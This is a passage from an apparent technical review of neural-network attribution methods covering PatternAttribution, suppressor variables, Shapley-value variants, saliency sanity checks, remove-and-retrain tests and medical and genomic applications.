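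PatternAttribution amounts to choosing a new baseline for every unit and input. In the example, the estimated distractor is (2, 2), where the output is 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input's distance from (2, 2) gives (0.5, 0), and so does integrated gradients from that baseline. For a linear model, the methods therefore differ in whether they compare the input with one that has no signal and no distractor, or with one that has no signal but the same distractor.

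### The evidence from VGG-16

The example is linear, so Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues had to show that deep networks also cancel distractors. They estimated patterns for VGG-16 from half of the ImageNet training photographs, which took three to four hours on four GPUs. They then subtracted the estimated signal from each unit's input and tried to predict the unit's output from the remainder. If the signal estimate is good, the remainder contains little information about the output.

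The weight direction did reasonably well in the first layer. In higher layers it was hardly better than a random direction, while the patterns removed much more of the information. This held on 50,000 photographs not used in the estimation. The result is good evidence that the weights of a deep network don't point along the signal, but weaker evidence for the heatmaps, because the patterns were chosen to do well on this same measure.

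A separate test evaluated whole heatmaps by replacing patches of 9 by 9 pixels with their average colour, starting with the highest attribution, and recording how quickly the predicted class lost probability. PatternAttribution with separate active and inactive patterns caused the fastest fall by a large margin. With the simpler linear pattern, PatternAttribution did worse than gradient × input and beat only a random order. This may be because the linear pattern had failed to capture much of the information in the fully connected layers, although it had done about as well as the separate patterns in most convolutional layers.

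In *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020) repeated the patch test on VGG-16 with more methods for comparison. PatternAttribution clearly beat integrated gradients, but it did about as well as Expected Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and the squared version of SmoothGrad. The large margin in the original paper is therefore partly due to comparison with weaker methods.

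They also found that PatternAttribution fails where the gradient is zero. They trained a network to compute 1 − ReLU(1 − z) from inputs that contained z and a distractor. When z was above 1, the output saturated and PatternAttribution gave the signal no credit. Integrated gradients credited the signal but also the distractor. Their own method averages PatternAttribution's modified gradients along the path from the baseline and multiplies the average by x − x'. It passed their combined test and had the best result on the patches.

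However, it doesn't remove the distractor completely. In a linear model, it multiplies each integrated gradient by the pattern, which gives (2.5, 0) in the two-feature example. The second feature correctly gets zero, but 2 of the 2.5 units assigned to the first feature still come from the distractor, and the attributions no longer add up to the output.

### A feature that predicts nothing by itself

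Statisticians call a feature like x_2 a suppressor variable. It is not associated with the target, but it improves predictions because it is related to another feature that is associated with the target. Suppose y and the distractor are normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2. Then x_1 alone accounts for 6 per cent of the variation in y, x_2 alone accounts for none, and the two together account for all of it.

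*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model then uses age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees a large attribution for age could wrongly conclude that older patients are at greater risk.

They argue that attributions should have a "statistical association property", under which a feature may get a non-zero attribution only if it is associated with the target. Most methods fail this. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked through a two-feature classification problem in which the noise in the features is correlated. The plain gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and the usual Shapley values all credited the suppressor,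 while the pattern method and PatternAttribution did not. (Their formula for integrated gradients contains squares that don't belong there. For a linear model, the attribution is just the weight times the distance from the baseline, and it is zero if the suppressor equals its baseline value.)

Ranking the features and keeping only the top ones doesn't solve the problem. In this setting, the ratio of the suppressor's weight to the informative feature's weight is −c × s_1/s_2, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and s_1 and s_2 are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative feature and the suppressor. With c = 0.8 and s_1 three times s_2, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large in magnitude as the informative feature's.

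The argument for crediting x_2 is that the model's output depends on it. Changing x_2 from 2 to 3 changes the output from 0.5 to −0.5. If the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (0, 1), only x_2 differs and the output falls to −1, so the sensitivity axiom requires a non-zero attribution for x_2. The association property requires that attribution to be zero, so no method can satisfy both on this model. PatternAttribution assigns the −1 to x_1, even though x_1 is the same in the baseline and the input.

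The counterargument is that x_2 never changes by itself in this example. If the distractor rises from 2 to 3, both features rise, the input becomes (3.5, 3), and the output stays at 0.5. The model uses x_2 to keep its output independent of the distractor.

This matters when someone audits a model. Suppose a hiring test measures ability but also favours younger applicants, and a model uses age to correct for that. Age would get a large attribution even though the predictions don't depend on it overall. Removing age would make the predictions less accurate and bias them towards younger applicants. But the attribution would look the same if the model did discriminate by age, so it can't show whether the model does.

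*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the target. Much of the dispute comes from using "importance" for both. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that gradient methods don't give the correct explanation even for a linear model. The attribution (2.5, −2) shows exactly how the model computes 0.5 from its inputs, and it is wrong only as an account of which inputs carry information about y.

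We can't decide between the two meanings by deleting features. Removing x_2 makes the model worse, so methods that assign importance to x_2 score better on such a test. Wilming and colleagues show that deletion tests themselves assign importance to the suppressor.

### True to the model or true to the data

A related but separate dispute concerns how Shapley values should replace missing features. Chen and colleagues call replacements that fit the known features observational, or "true to the data", and replacements that ignore them interventional, or "true to the model". They trained a linear model on health data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, without body mass index as an input. Body mass index received no credit under the interventional values but some under the observational values, because it is correlated with features such as waist circumference.

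They then compared the versions on two tasks. In the first, they ranked each loan applicant's features and set up to ten of them to the average, one by one. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional value of a feature is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the model's log-odds change when the feature moves to the average.

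The other task used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random, simulated a drug response from them, and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to keep only some of a group of correlated genes. The observational ranking identified more of the 40 genes. But training the model with a penalty that spreads weight over correlated genes also spread the credit among them, without changing the attribution method. The choice of model can therefore matter as much to a biologist as the choice of attribution method.

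Neither task tests for suppressors, and attributions that are true to the data in this sense can still credit them. In the two-feature example, with the standard deviations above, the observational Shapley values are 0.32 for x_1 and 0.18 for x_2. The suppressor x_2 gets credit because learning its value after x_1 improves the estimate of y. Observational Shapley values thus credit both correlated features that the model ignores and suppressors that it uses, whereas PatternAttribution credits neither in a linear model.

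Chen and colleagues recommend being true to the model for most purposes. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that this separates the model from the setting where people use it, making its effect on real populations harder to assess. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial, and computes both versions for predictions from US census data.

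### Suppressors in non-linear models

PatternNet and PatternAttribution treat units one at a time, and they have shown weaknesses on non-linear tasks with suppressors. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, propose a method called PatternLocal that treats the network as a whole:

1. Fit a linear model to the network's behaviour around the input, for example with LIME or the gradient.
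2. Take training examples and give more weight to those close to the input.
3. Measure how each feature varies with the linear model's output across these examples, as the pattern method does.

PatternLocal uses the fitted output rather than the true label, because using the label would explain the task instead of the network. On synthetic images of shapes hidden in correlated noise, its attributions matched the known shapes better than those of other methods. It needs access to the training data and usually a coarser description of the input, such as patches instead of pixels.

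Their simplest example has three features, x = (s_1 + d, s_2 − d, d), and a label that depends on whether s_1 and s_2 have the same sign. The ideal model computes (x_1 − x_3)(x_2 + x_3), so it uses x_3 only to remove d. With s_1 = 1, s_2 = 2 and d = 0.5, the gradient is (2, 1, −1), which gives x_3 a nonzero attribution. PatternLocal assigns x_3 zero attribution because the covariance between x_3 and the linear model's output is proportional to 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. This calculation uses covariances from the whole dataset. If the method uses only a very small neighbourhood, the correlations between the features almost vanish and the attribution to x_3 is nonzero again.

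The example also shows a weakness in the association property. The label is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever the value of x_1, and the same is true of x_2. Each of the three features is independent of the label on its own, so under this property none of them could receive credit. Distinguishing x_3 from the other two requires looking at combinations of features. Together, x_1 and x_2 help to predict the label without x_3, but adding x_3 to either one alone does not improve the prediction.

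A simple precaution is to compare each feature's attribution with its correlation to the model's output. In the linear example, x_2 has an attribution of −2 and a correlation of 0, which suggests that it is a suppressor. In a network with interactions, the same mismatch can also mean that the feature matters only in combination with others, so it is worth examining the feature further before trusting or dismissing its attribution.

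## Testing whether a map reflects the trained network

Shifting the encoding of an image should leave its heatmap unchanged. Replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers should change the heatmap greatly, because the network then recognises nothing. If the heatmap stays the same after the weights are replaced, it can't show what the network learned in training.

Researchers also delete the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest, or build tasks with a known right answer. Each of these experiments can rule something out, but none fully answers the objection from 2017 that a bad result may come from the data, the network or the method.

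### Random weights and random labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the heatmap for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one next to the output, with random numbers and compute the heatmap again.
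3. Do the same for the next layer down, and continue until no trained weights are left.
4. Measure how similar each new heatmap is to the original.

They measured similarity in several ways. Rank correlation compares how two heatmaps rank the pixels, and they computed it with both signed and absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of two pictures by brightness, contrast and pattern. Another measure compares the directions of the edges.

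The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed clearly, so Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. For gradient × input and integrated gradients, the result depended on the measure. The signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the absolute values stayed correlated, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of Inception were randomized.

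Even Grad-CAM's pass depends on how similarity is measured. On Inception, its maps were among the least changed when measured by SSIM, as were those of Guided Backpropagation. This may be because smooth blobs score as similar to each other on SSIM.

In a second version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the digits and clothes and trained networks until they had memorised the labels of over 95 per cent of the training images. These networks did no better than guessing on new images. Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave many pixels a different sign than they had with the true labels, but the shape of the digit was still clearly visible. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive values to most of the digit. A viewer could easily mistake these maps for sensible explanations, even though the network had learned nothing general.

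An edge detector uses no network, yet its pictures look much like those of the methods that failed. Even plain gradients can trace edges in an untrained network. Suppose a network applies one random 3-by-3 filter across the image, passes the results through ReLUs and sums the outputs. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. The same ones are active throughout a uniform region, so the gradient is constant there, but at an edge the pattern changes and so does the gradient. A heatmap that follows an object's outline is therefore no evidence that the network recognised the object.

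### Why Guided Backpropagation recovers the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain the failure of Guided Backpropagation in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They start with a random-weight network that has one layer of filters, a ReLU after each, and a final layer that adds up the results for each class. Because Guided Backpropagation drops inactive filters and those with negative weights for the class, each patch of the image receives a sum of filters that all respond positively to it. The random differences between these filters average out, leaving what they have in common, which is the patch itself.

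For example, suppose a patch has two pixels with the values (1, 0). Four filters are active on it, two equal to (1, 1) and two equal to (1, −1). For the class "dog", one filter of each pair has a weight of 1 and the other −1.

- The plain gradient adds all four with their weights, so they cancel and the result is (0, 0).
- Guided Backpropagation drops the two with negative weights and returns (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), a brighter copy of the patch.
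- For the class "cat", suppose all the weights have the opposite sign. Guided Backpropagation then uses the other two filters and again returns (2, 0).

With many random filters, the gradient is noise instead of exactly zero, while Guided Backpropagation returns an approximate copy of the image regardless of the class. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, would keep the error below 0.1. Adding more layers barely changes the result, and adding max-pooling makes DeconvNet behave much like Guided Backpropagation.

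The behaviour seems to persist in trained networks, although this argument doesn't carry over directly because their weights are not random. Nie and colleagues used a trained VGG-16 to compute maps for a photograph of a tabby cat, comparing the results across randomly chosen classes. The plain gradient changed greatly from class to class, while the maps from Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same.

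### Signs and black pixels

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied to an early version of the randomisation test in *A Note About* (2018). They trace their method's apparent failure on digits to two choices in the analysis: taking absolute values and counting the black pixels.

About 80 per cent of a typical digit image is black. With a black baseline, those pixels get zero attribution in any network, so two maps of the same digit agree on most of their pixels regardless of which networks produced them. Even if the remaining 20 per cent had unrelated positive values in the two maps, the rank correlation between the maps would be about 0.98.

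Sundararajan and Taly averaged their results over 50 digits. With absolute values and all the pixels included, the correlation between the trained network's maps and the randomised network's maps stayed near 1. When they left out the black pixels, it fell to about 0.4. The remaining correlation comes from the factor x_i − x'_i, which is the same for both networks. Multiplying one image by two unrelated sets of random numbers gives maps with a correlation of 0.42. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0 even with the black pixels included.

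This defends the numbers that integrated gradients produces well, but the pictures less well. Many heatmaps show absolute values, and in those the digit remains visible whatever the network has learned. Sundararajan and Taly agree that the display needs more care. They also point out that the total attribution, which by completeness equals the change in the class's logit, shrank towards zero as the network lost its trained weights. The colours don't show this, but a reader who sees the total next to the map has some chance of noticing that the network is broken.

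### When noise gets the best score

Other objections concern the test itself. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a method that returned new random numbers each time would get an excellent score. SSIM contains the covariance between patches of the two maps, which is zero on average if the maps are independent noise, so the method would look extremely sensitive to the weights. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps the plain gradient do well on this test.

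Binder and colleagues also argue that an accurate map should not change completely when layers are randomised from the top. The lower layers stay as they were, and if their output doesn't depend on a patch of grass, the network's output can't either. Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of units has activations ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, and the stronger group's total contribution to the next unit is positive. With random weights, the weaker group contributes more only about 3 per cent of the time.

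Some networks also have connections that skip a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits stayed strongly correlated with their original values because much of the signal bypassed that layer. A faithful map therefore had to stay similar to the one from before randomisation.

They then compared methods by replacing the 30 highest-ranked patches of a photograph with blurred ones and measuring how far the score fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. However, blurring destroys edges and texture, which Guided Backpropagation highlights. A method could therefore do well on this test by finding detail in the photograph while relying little on the network's weights.

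Binder and colleagues still accept that random weights should change a map. They advise using the test only as a pass or fail, not to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, although even a pass or fail depends on keeping the signs of the attributions and leaving out pixels that match the baseline.

### Tasks where Guided Backpropagation passes

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task can determine whether a method passes a sanity check. When a digit is the only thing in a picture, the right map for a trained network highlights the digit, but an untrained network may respond to it too, so the two maps can be similar even if the method is sound. ImageNet photographs often have a single object in the centre, which causes the same problem.

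They therefore built tasks in which the trained network has to ignore part of the picture:

- In one, the picture contains a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learns to name the digit and another to name the shape, each with 99 per cent accuracy.
- In another, two small photographs appear together, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label depends only on the one from a first group of five classes. A ResNet-18 reached about 77 per cent accuracy.

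Guided Backpropagation passed on both. In the examples shown, its map for the trained network highlighted the relevant object, while its map for a random network covered both objects. The plain gradient did the same, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in this test to prefer either method.

The evidence consists of example pictures without similarity scores and covers only two methods, but it does disprove the strong claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the network. The original result still matters to most users because their photographs often show a single object, and on such photographs Guided Backpropagation can give nearly the same map for a trained network and a broken one.

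### Deleting pixels, with and without retraining

Removal tests, such as the deletion tests of Spectral IG and LIFT-CAM, use the network that the user wants to explain, without retraining it. But the network may fail only because an image with parts removed looks unnatural.

Hooker and colleagues measured how serious this is with a ResNet-50 that classified 76.7 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced 90 per cent of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5 per cent. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it.

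Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images, and average over five training runs.

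If the highest-ranked pixels are replaced, a better ranking should cause a larger fall in accuracy. A random ranking and an edge filter, neither of which uses the network, serve as comparisons. The opposite test keeps the highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest, so a better ranking should preserve more accuracy.

They applied both tests to ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). The table gives the accuracy in per cent. On undamaged photographs, accuracy was 66.7 per cent for Birdsnap and 84.5 per cent for Food 101.

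| Ranking | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, only top 10% kept | Food 101, top 90% removed | Food 101, only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.1 | 37.2 | 68.4 | 68.1 |
| Edge filter | 44.3 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 69.1 |
| Plain gradient | 56.1 | 57.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 60.3 | 62.6 | 80.9 | 82.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0 | 64.6 | 83.1 | 83.3 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4 | 55.3 | 8.3 | 73.1 |
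| SmoothGrad-Squared of integrated gradients | 14.9 | 55.9 | 27.8 | 72.9 |
| VarGrad | 9.2 | 55.0 | 15.7 | 74.2 |

Judged by the removal columns, integrated gradients did much worse than chance. Removing the 90 per cent of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest cost less than 2 percentage points on Birdsnap. Only the squared and variance versions beat the random ranking, and they beat it by a wide margin. Results on ImageNet followed the same pattern. (The paper says that the plain gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than random at every level of removal. Its own figures contain exceptions, such as Guided Backpropagation on Birdsnap with 10 per cent removed.)

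### Informative pixels at both ends

On Birdsnap, keeping only the 10 per cent of pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest gave an accuracy of 62.6 per cent, compared with 37.2 per cent for random pixels, so the method does find informative pixels. But keeping only the 10 per cent it ranked lowest, which are the pixels left in the removal test, was almost as good, with an accuracy of 60.3 per cent.

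The most likely reason is that the ranking used signed values, so the lowest-ranked pixels had strongly negative attributions rather than attributions near zero. In photographs, the sign of a gradient often depends on the background, so pixels of the same object can end up at both ends of the ranking. Hooker and colleagues also tried squaring a single attribution before ranking, which discards the sign, and the three methods that had done worse than random then did slightly better. The treatment of signs also changed the outcome of the randomisation test.

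Squaring alone doesn't explain the large gains of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, and Hooker and colleagues leave the cause open. They noticed that both methods removed whole objects, whereas the others removed pixels scattered over the picture. A new network can often fill in a missing pixel from its neighbours, so ROAR gives better scores to methods that highlight compact regions. The original network may have relied on such a region, but a smooth map can also be compact for other reasons.

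The pattern of deleted pixels can also help the new network. If a method deletes exactly the pixels of a heron, it leaves a heron-shaped grey hole that the network can learn to recognise. A random pattern contains no such clue, so this effect could lower an accurate method's score.

In one test, Guided Backpropagation's maps barely depended on the trained weights. Yet on Birdsnap, its squared and averaged version reduced accuracy to 5.2 per cent, which was as good as any method tested. Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks generally identify different methods as most faithful.

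### A question about the data instead of the network

Retraining solves the problem of unnatural images, but the result describes the new network rather than the one the user wanted to explain. Suppose every photograph of a ship has the same logo in two corners, and the trained network uses only the one on the left. A correct attribution highlights that logo. If we delete the left logo and retrain, the new network learns to use the one on the right and its accuracy hardly falls, so ROAR gives the correct attribution a bad score.

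Hooker and colleagues discuss this limit, arguing that if accuracy falls, the deleted pixels were very probably informative to the original network. If it doesn't fall, the pixels may have been uninformative, or the remaining pixels may have contained the same information. Testing several levels of removal can reveal this duplication, because accuracy drops sharply once the last copy is gone.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" defends retraining with an experiment on artificial data in which only four of 16 features carry the signal. It ranks the other 12 features highest, which it calls the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly as these 12 features were removed. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until all 12 were gone. The paper concludes that the ranking wrongly looked good without retraining and that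 retraining showed it was bad.

But their data also contain a distractor, which all 16 features share in different proportions. The best linear model for such data normally also puts weight on the 12 features that carry no signal, as suppressor variables that help cancel the distractor. The original model therefore relied on those features, which is partly why removing them lowered its accuracy. A retrained model can cancel the distractor using the four remaining features. The test without retraining thus partly reflected what the original model used, while ROAR correctly identified which features carry the signal.

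ROAR also measures a method's average performance on a dataset, not the quality of a particular map. Testing one method on one dataset requires training 25 new networks, five at each of five removal levels, so someone checking a single heatmap will usually have to do without retraining. A useful control is then to delete the same number of pixels in similar but randomly placed patches and report how much further the score falls when the map's ranking is used.

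### Known answers from a simulated system

A task with planted patterns, such as the GATA1 and TAL1 patterns in DNA, tests a method only if the network performs well enough to show that the network has found them. Simulated physical systems allow a more detailed check because their equations give a number for every input.

In August 2026, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* used the Lorenz-63 system for this purpose. A network with three hidden layers learned to predict the system's three variables a short time ahead. It accounted for 99.99 per cent of the variation in new data. The equations give the true slope of each future value with respect to each present one, without any use of the network. The paper combined these slopes into a separate reference for each family of methods:

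- For the plain gradient, the reference is the true slope itself.
- For gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation, it is the slope multiplied by the variable's value.
- For integrated gradients and Shapley values, it is the slope averaged along the path from the baseline and multiplied by the distance from it.

When the attribution methods were compared with the reference for their own family, they had the right sign in 90 to 100 per cent of cases, and the sizes of their attributions had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with the true sizes. Against the reference for another family, the sign was right in 65 to 76 per cent of cases and the correlation was 0.19 to 0.33. These correlations exclude a version of relevance propagation that passes on only positive contributions, which agreed less well. A benchmark that used one "true explanation" for all methods would therefore have given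 low scores to methods that closely matched their own reference.

The comparison tests the network more than the attribution methods, because software can compute the network's gradient almost exactly. If that gradient differs from the true slope, the network has learned the wrong slope. This happened most in the two lobes of the system, where the forecasts were best. Small errors hardly grow there, so a network can predict well even if its slopes are wrong. Between the lobes, where small changes grow quickly, the forecasts were worse but the attributions agreed better with the equations. An accurate prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that the attribution describes the real system, even when it describes the network correctly.

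Real weather models show similar gaps. The same paper describes a 2026 study by Tian and colleagues, who compared the gradients of GraphCast, a neural network for weather forecasting, with those of a conventional physical model. GraphCast's gradients overestimated the effect of moisture by a factor of about ten and lacked the upstream influences expected from physics. Because the physical model is itself an approximation, its gradients provide a check here but not a known correct answer.

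### Known answers about causes

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) compares attributions with a different kind of known answer, the true effect of changing a feature. Its benchmark generates systems of 100 to 1,000 features in which some features cause others, with random noise added to each. The equations that define each system give the true effect of changing a feature, including its effects on later features. The benchmark measures the rank correlation between attributions and these effects. Ordinary integrated gradients, computed with 100 steps and a baseline of zeros, serves as a comparison that uses no information about which features cause others.

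The two versions of the method can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose x_1 determines x_2, so that the two are always equal, and a network outputs x_2 and ignores x_1. At (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives 0 to x_1 and 1 to x_2, which is correct for the network. In the system as a whole, x_1 is the cause, so someone who wants to change the outcome should start with x_1. The integrated gradients result would therefore count as a mistake on a benchmark of causal effects.

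The comparison is also uneven because, in the main benchmark, the causal method receives the system's true equations, which users rarely have. The results therefore don't show how much of its advantage would remain with estimated equations.

### What to infer from a pass or a failure

The randomisation test is the easiest to run on one's own network. The user should first check that the predictions change when the weights do, then keep the attributions' signs and leave out pixels that match the baseline. A removal test without retraining comes next, with random patches as a control. Building a small task with a planted answer takes longer, but it is the only one of these tests that can detect attribution to the wrong feature when the user doesn't know what to expect.

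| Test | What a failure rules out | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Using such maps to tell a trained network from a broken one on this kind of image | The map may have changed only because it is noisy, and may still credit the wrong pixels |
| Random labels | Reading the map as evidence of what the network learned about the labels | The map may follow the training labels in general but be wrong about this prediction |
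| Removal from the same network | Relying on the ranking to find pixels whose removal, done this way, lowers the score most | The score may have fallen because the picture looked unnatural |
| Removal with retraining | Treating the top-ranked pixels as the only ones that carry information about the class | The original network may not have used that information |
| Known answer | Trusting the method on tasks of this kind, provided the network itself solved the task as intended | The method may fail on real data with other kinds of interaction |

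## What the maps have found and what may be concluded from them

Practitioners have also used attributions to look for things nobody planted, such as a fault in a network, a bias in the training photographs or an unknown pattern in DNA. Such a finding is convincing if someone has confirmed it without relying on the attribution, for example by reading the network's design, counting the photographs or editing the DNA of living cells.

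### Finds confirmed another way

Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule acts on a given protein. The network's inputs describe each atom by its element, and each pair of atoms by their bond or their distance in the molecule. In one version of the network, several atoms in the same molecule got identical attributions even though they were bonded to different atoms. This was suspicious because an atom's behaviour depends on its neighbours.

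They then examined the architecture and found that it did not fully convolve the atom and pair features, so information about an atom's surroundings was not properly mixed into its own features. As a result, all atoms of the same element with the same number of bonds of each type contributed equally to the output. For example, the network could not distinguish the oxygen in a ketone from the oxygen in an amide, because each has one double bond. The attributions had only suggested this flaw, since two atoms can get equal values by chance, and inspecting the architecture confirmed it.

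Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a VGG-16 network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each word from an image search engine. The network did well on other images from the search engine but reached only 82 per cent accuracy on the test set. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network mistook several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. In the search results, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women, which confirmed the bias. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, the retrained network reached 90 per cent, and its heatmaps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

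The photographs were certainly biased, but the size of the improvement is less certain because the paper does not make clear whether both accuracies were measured on the same test set. The heatmaps don't show how much the first network relied on gender. A classifier that labelled every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would be right for (78 + 93)/2 = 85.5 per cent of the search images, but for only 50 per cent of a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each job. If the test set was balanced like this, a network with 82 per cent accuracy must have used other evidence too. Measuring accuracy separately for men and women would have exposed the problem without any heatmap, but only if someone had already thought to check gender, and here that idea came from the heatmaps.

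Genomics researchers routinely use attributions to find motifs, the short DNA patterns that proteins recognise. A network that predicts where proteins bind has to learn these patterns, and DeepLIFT can score every letter of every sequence. The program TF-MoDISco then cuts out the short stretches with high scores, groups similar ones, and averages each group into a motif. Averaging reduces random errors in individual attributions, but not errors that the method makes consistently.

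In *Base-resolution models of transcription-factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) applied both steps to BPNet, a network that predicts the binding of four proteins in mouse stem cells. They found that one of them, Nanog, binds preferentially to sites spaced by whole turns of the DNA helix, and that some proteins help others bind without getting the same help in return. They then edited letters in the cells' DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR and measured binding again, and the results supported the one-way effect. This experiment is stronger evidence than a plausible map because it tests the cell as well as the network, but it covers only the edited sites. Later networks such as ChromBPNet, which predicts how accessible DNA is to proteins, also combine letter scores with TF-MoDISco.

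### Finds that still need a check

Other findings are based on the attributions alone. Sundararajan and colleagues computed attributions for a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from retinal photographs. In one photograph, the edges of the lesions had positive attributions and the interiors had negative ones, so the researchers concluded that the network focuses on the boundaries.

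The black baseline allows another reading if the lesions are dark, as bleeding in the retina is. Suppose the score is 1 minus the brightness of one pixel, so that darkness is evidence for disease. A pixel with brightness 0.2 gets an attribution of −0.2 from a black baseline and +0.8 from a white one. With a black baseline, a negative attribution can therefore fall on the dark area that the network relies on. Filling the interior of the lesions with the colour of the surrounding retina and rerunning the network would help decide between the two readings.

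The same paper describes a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. Integrated gradients showed that "total number" sensibly counted towards a numeric answer, but that "charles" counted towards a yes-or-no answer, which makes no sense as a rule. This is easy to check by replacing "charles" with other names and counting how often the prediction changes.

Selvaraju and colleagues give a similar example from a network that answers questions about pictures. When asked what a person was hitting, the network answered "tennis ball", but the heatmap did not highlight the ball. They conclude that the network inferred the answer from the context. If so, erasing the ball from the picture should not change the answer.

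### Doctors who see the heatmap

A correct attribution may still not help the person who looks at it. Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) tested whether attributions help doctors in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 retinal photographs from 1,612 patients with diabetes. They worked without help, with the network's predicted grades, or with those grades and an integrated gradients heatmap. The table gives the results for detecting moderate or worse disease.

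| Help given | Diseased eyes detected (%) | Other eyes correctly cleared (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4 | 96.6 |
| Predicted grades | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Predicted grades and heatmap | 88.7 | 95.5 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the predicted grades. The heatmap added 1.2 percentage points, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the averages. For patients without the disease, doctors who saw grades and heatmaps graded less accurately than doctors without help. This may be because a heatmap colours part of the image even when the eye is healthy, which can make a harmless spot look suspicious. The study is good evidence that predictions can help doctors, but it gives little reason to expect that adding a heatmap helps much more.

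### Heatmaps and radiologists' outlines

Hospitals also use heatmaps to show where a disease is. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared heatmaps from seven methods, including integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM, with outlines drawn by radiologists. The networks' task was to detect ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart, and the presence of a tube or pacemaker.

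Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. A separate group drew a second set, which showed how well one expert's outline matches another's. The comparison used two measures:

- Overlap is the area that two outlines share, divided by the area that either of them covers.
- The hit rate is the share of cases in which the brightest point of the heatmap, or the point a radiologist chose as most typical, lies inside the reference outline.

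Grad-CAM with a DenseNet was generally the best method, but on average its overlap was 26.6 per cent worse than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4 per cent worse. For lung lesions, its overlap was 76.2 per cent worse. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. Missed diagnoses don't explain it, because the comparison included only X-rays on which the network had detected the finding. Grad-CAM's overlap was better than the radiologists' on two findings, including consolidation (fluid or other material filling part of the lung), where it was 56.1 per cent better.

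The network detected tubes and other devices accurately, ranking an X-ray with a device above one without 96.9 per cent of the time, but the average overlap between the Grad-CAM map and the device was only 0.163. The map's coarse grid probably explains some of the low overlap. If a device covers 2 per cent of the image and the highlighted blob covers 12 per cent, the overlap can't exceed 2/12, or 0.17, even if the blob contains the whole device. The hit rate, which doesn't penalise large blobs, was also low, at 0.357, though a thin tube is easy to miss by a few pixels.

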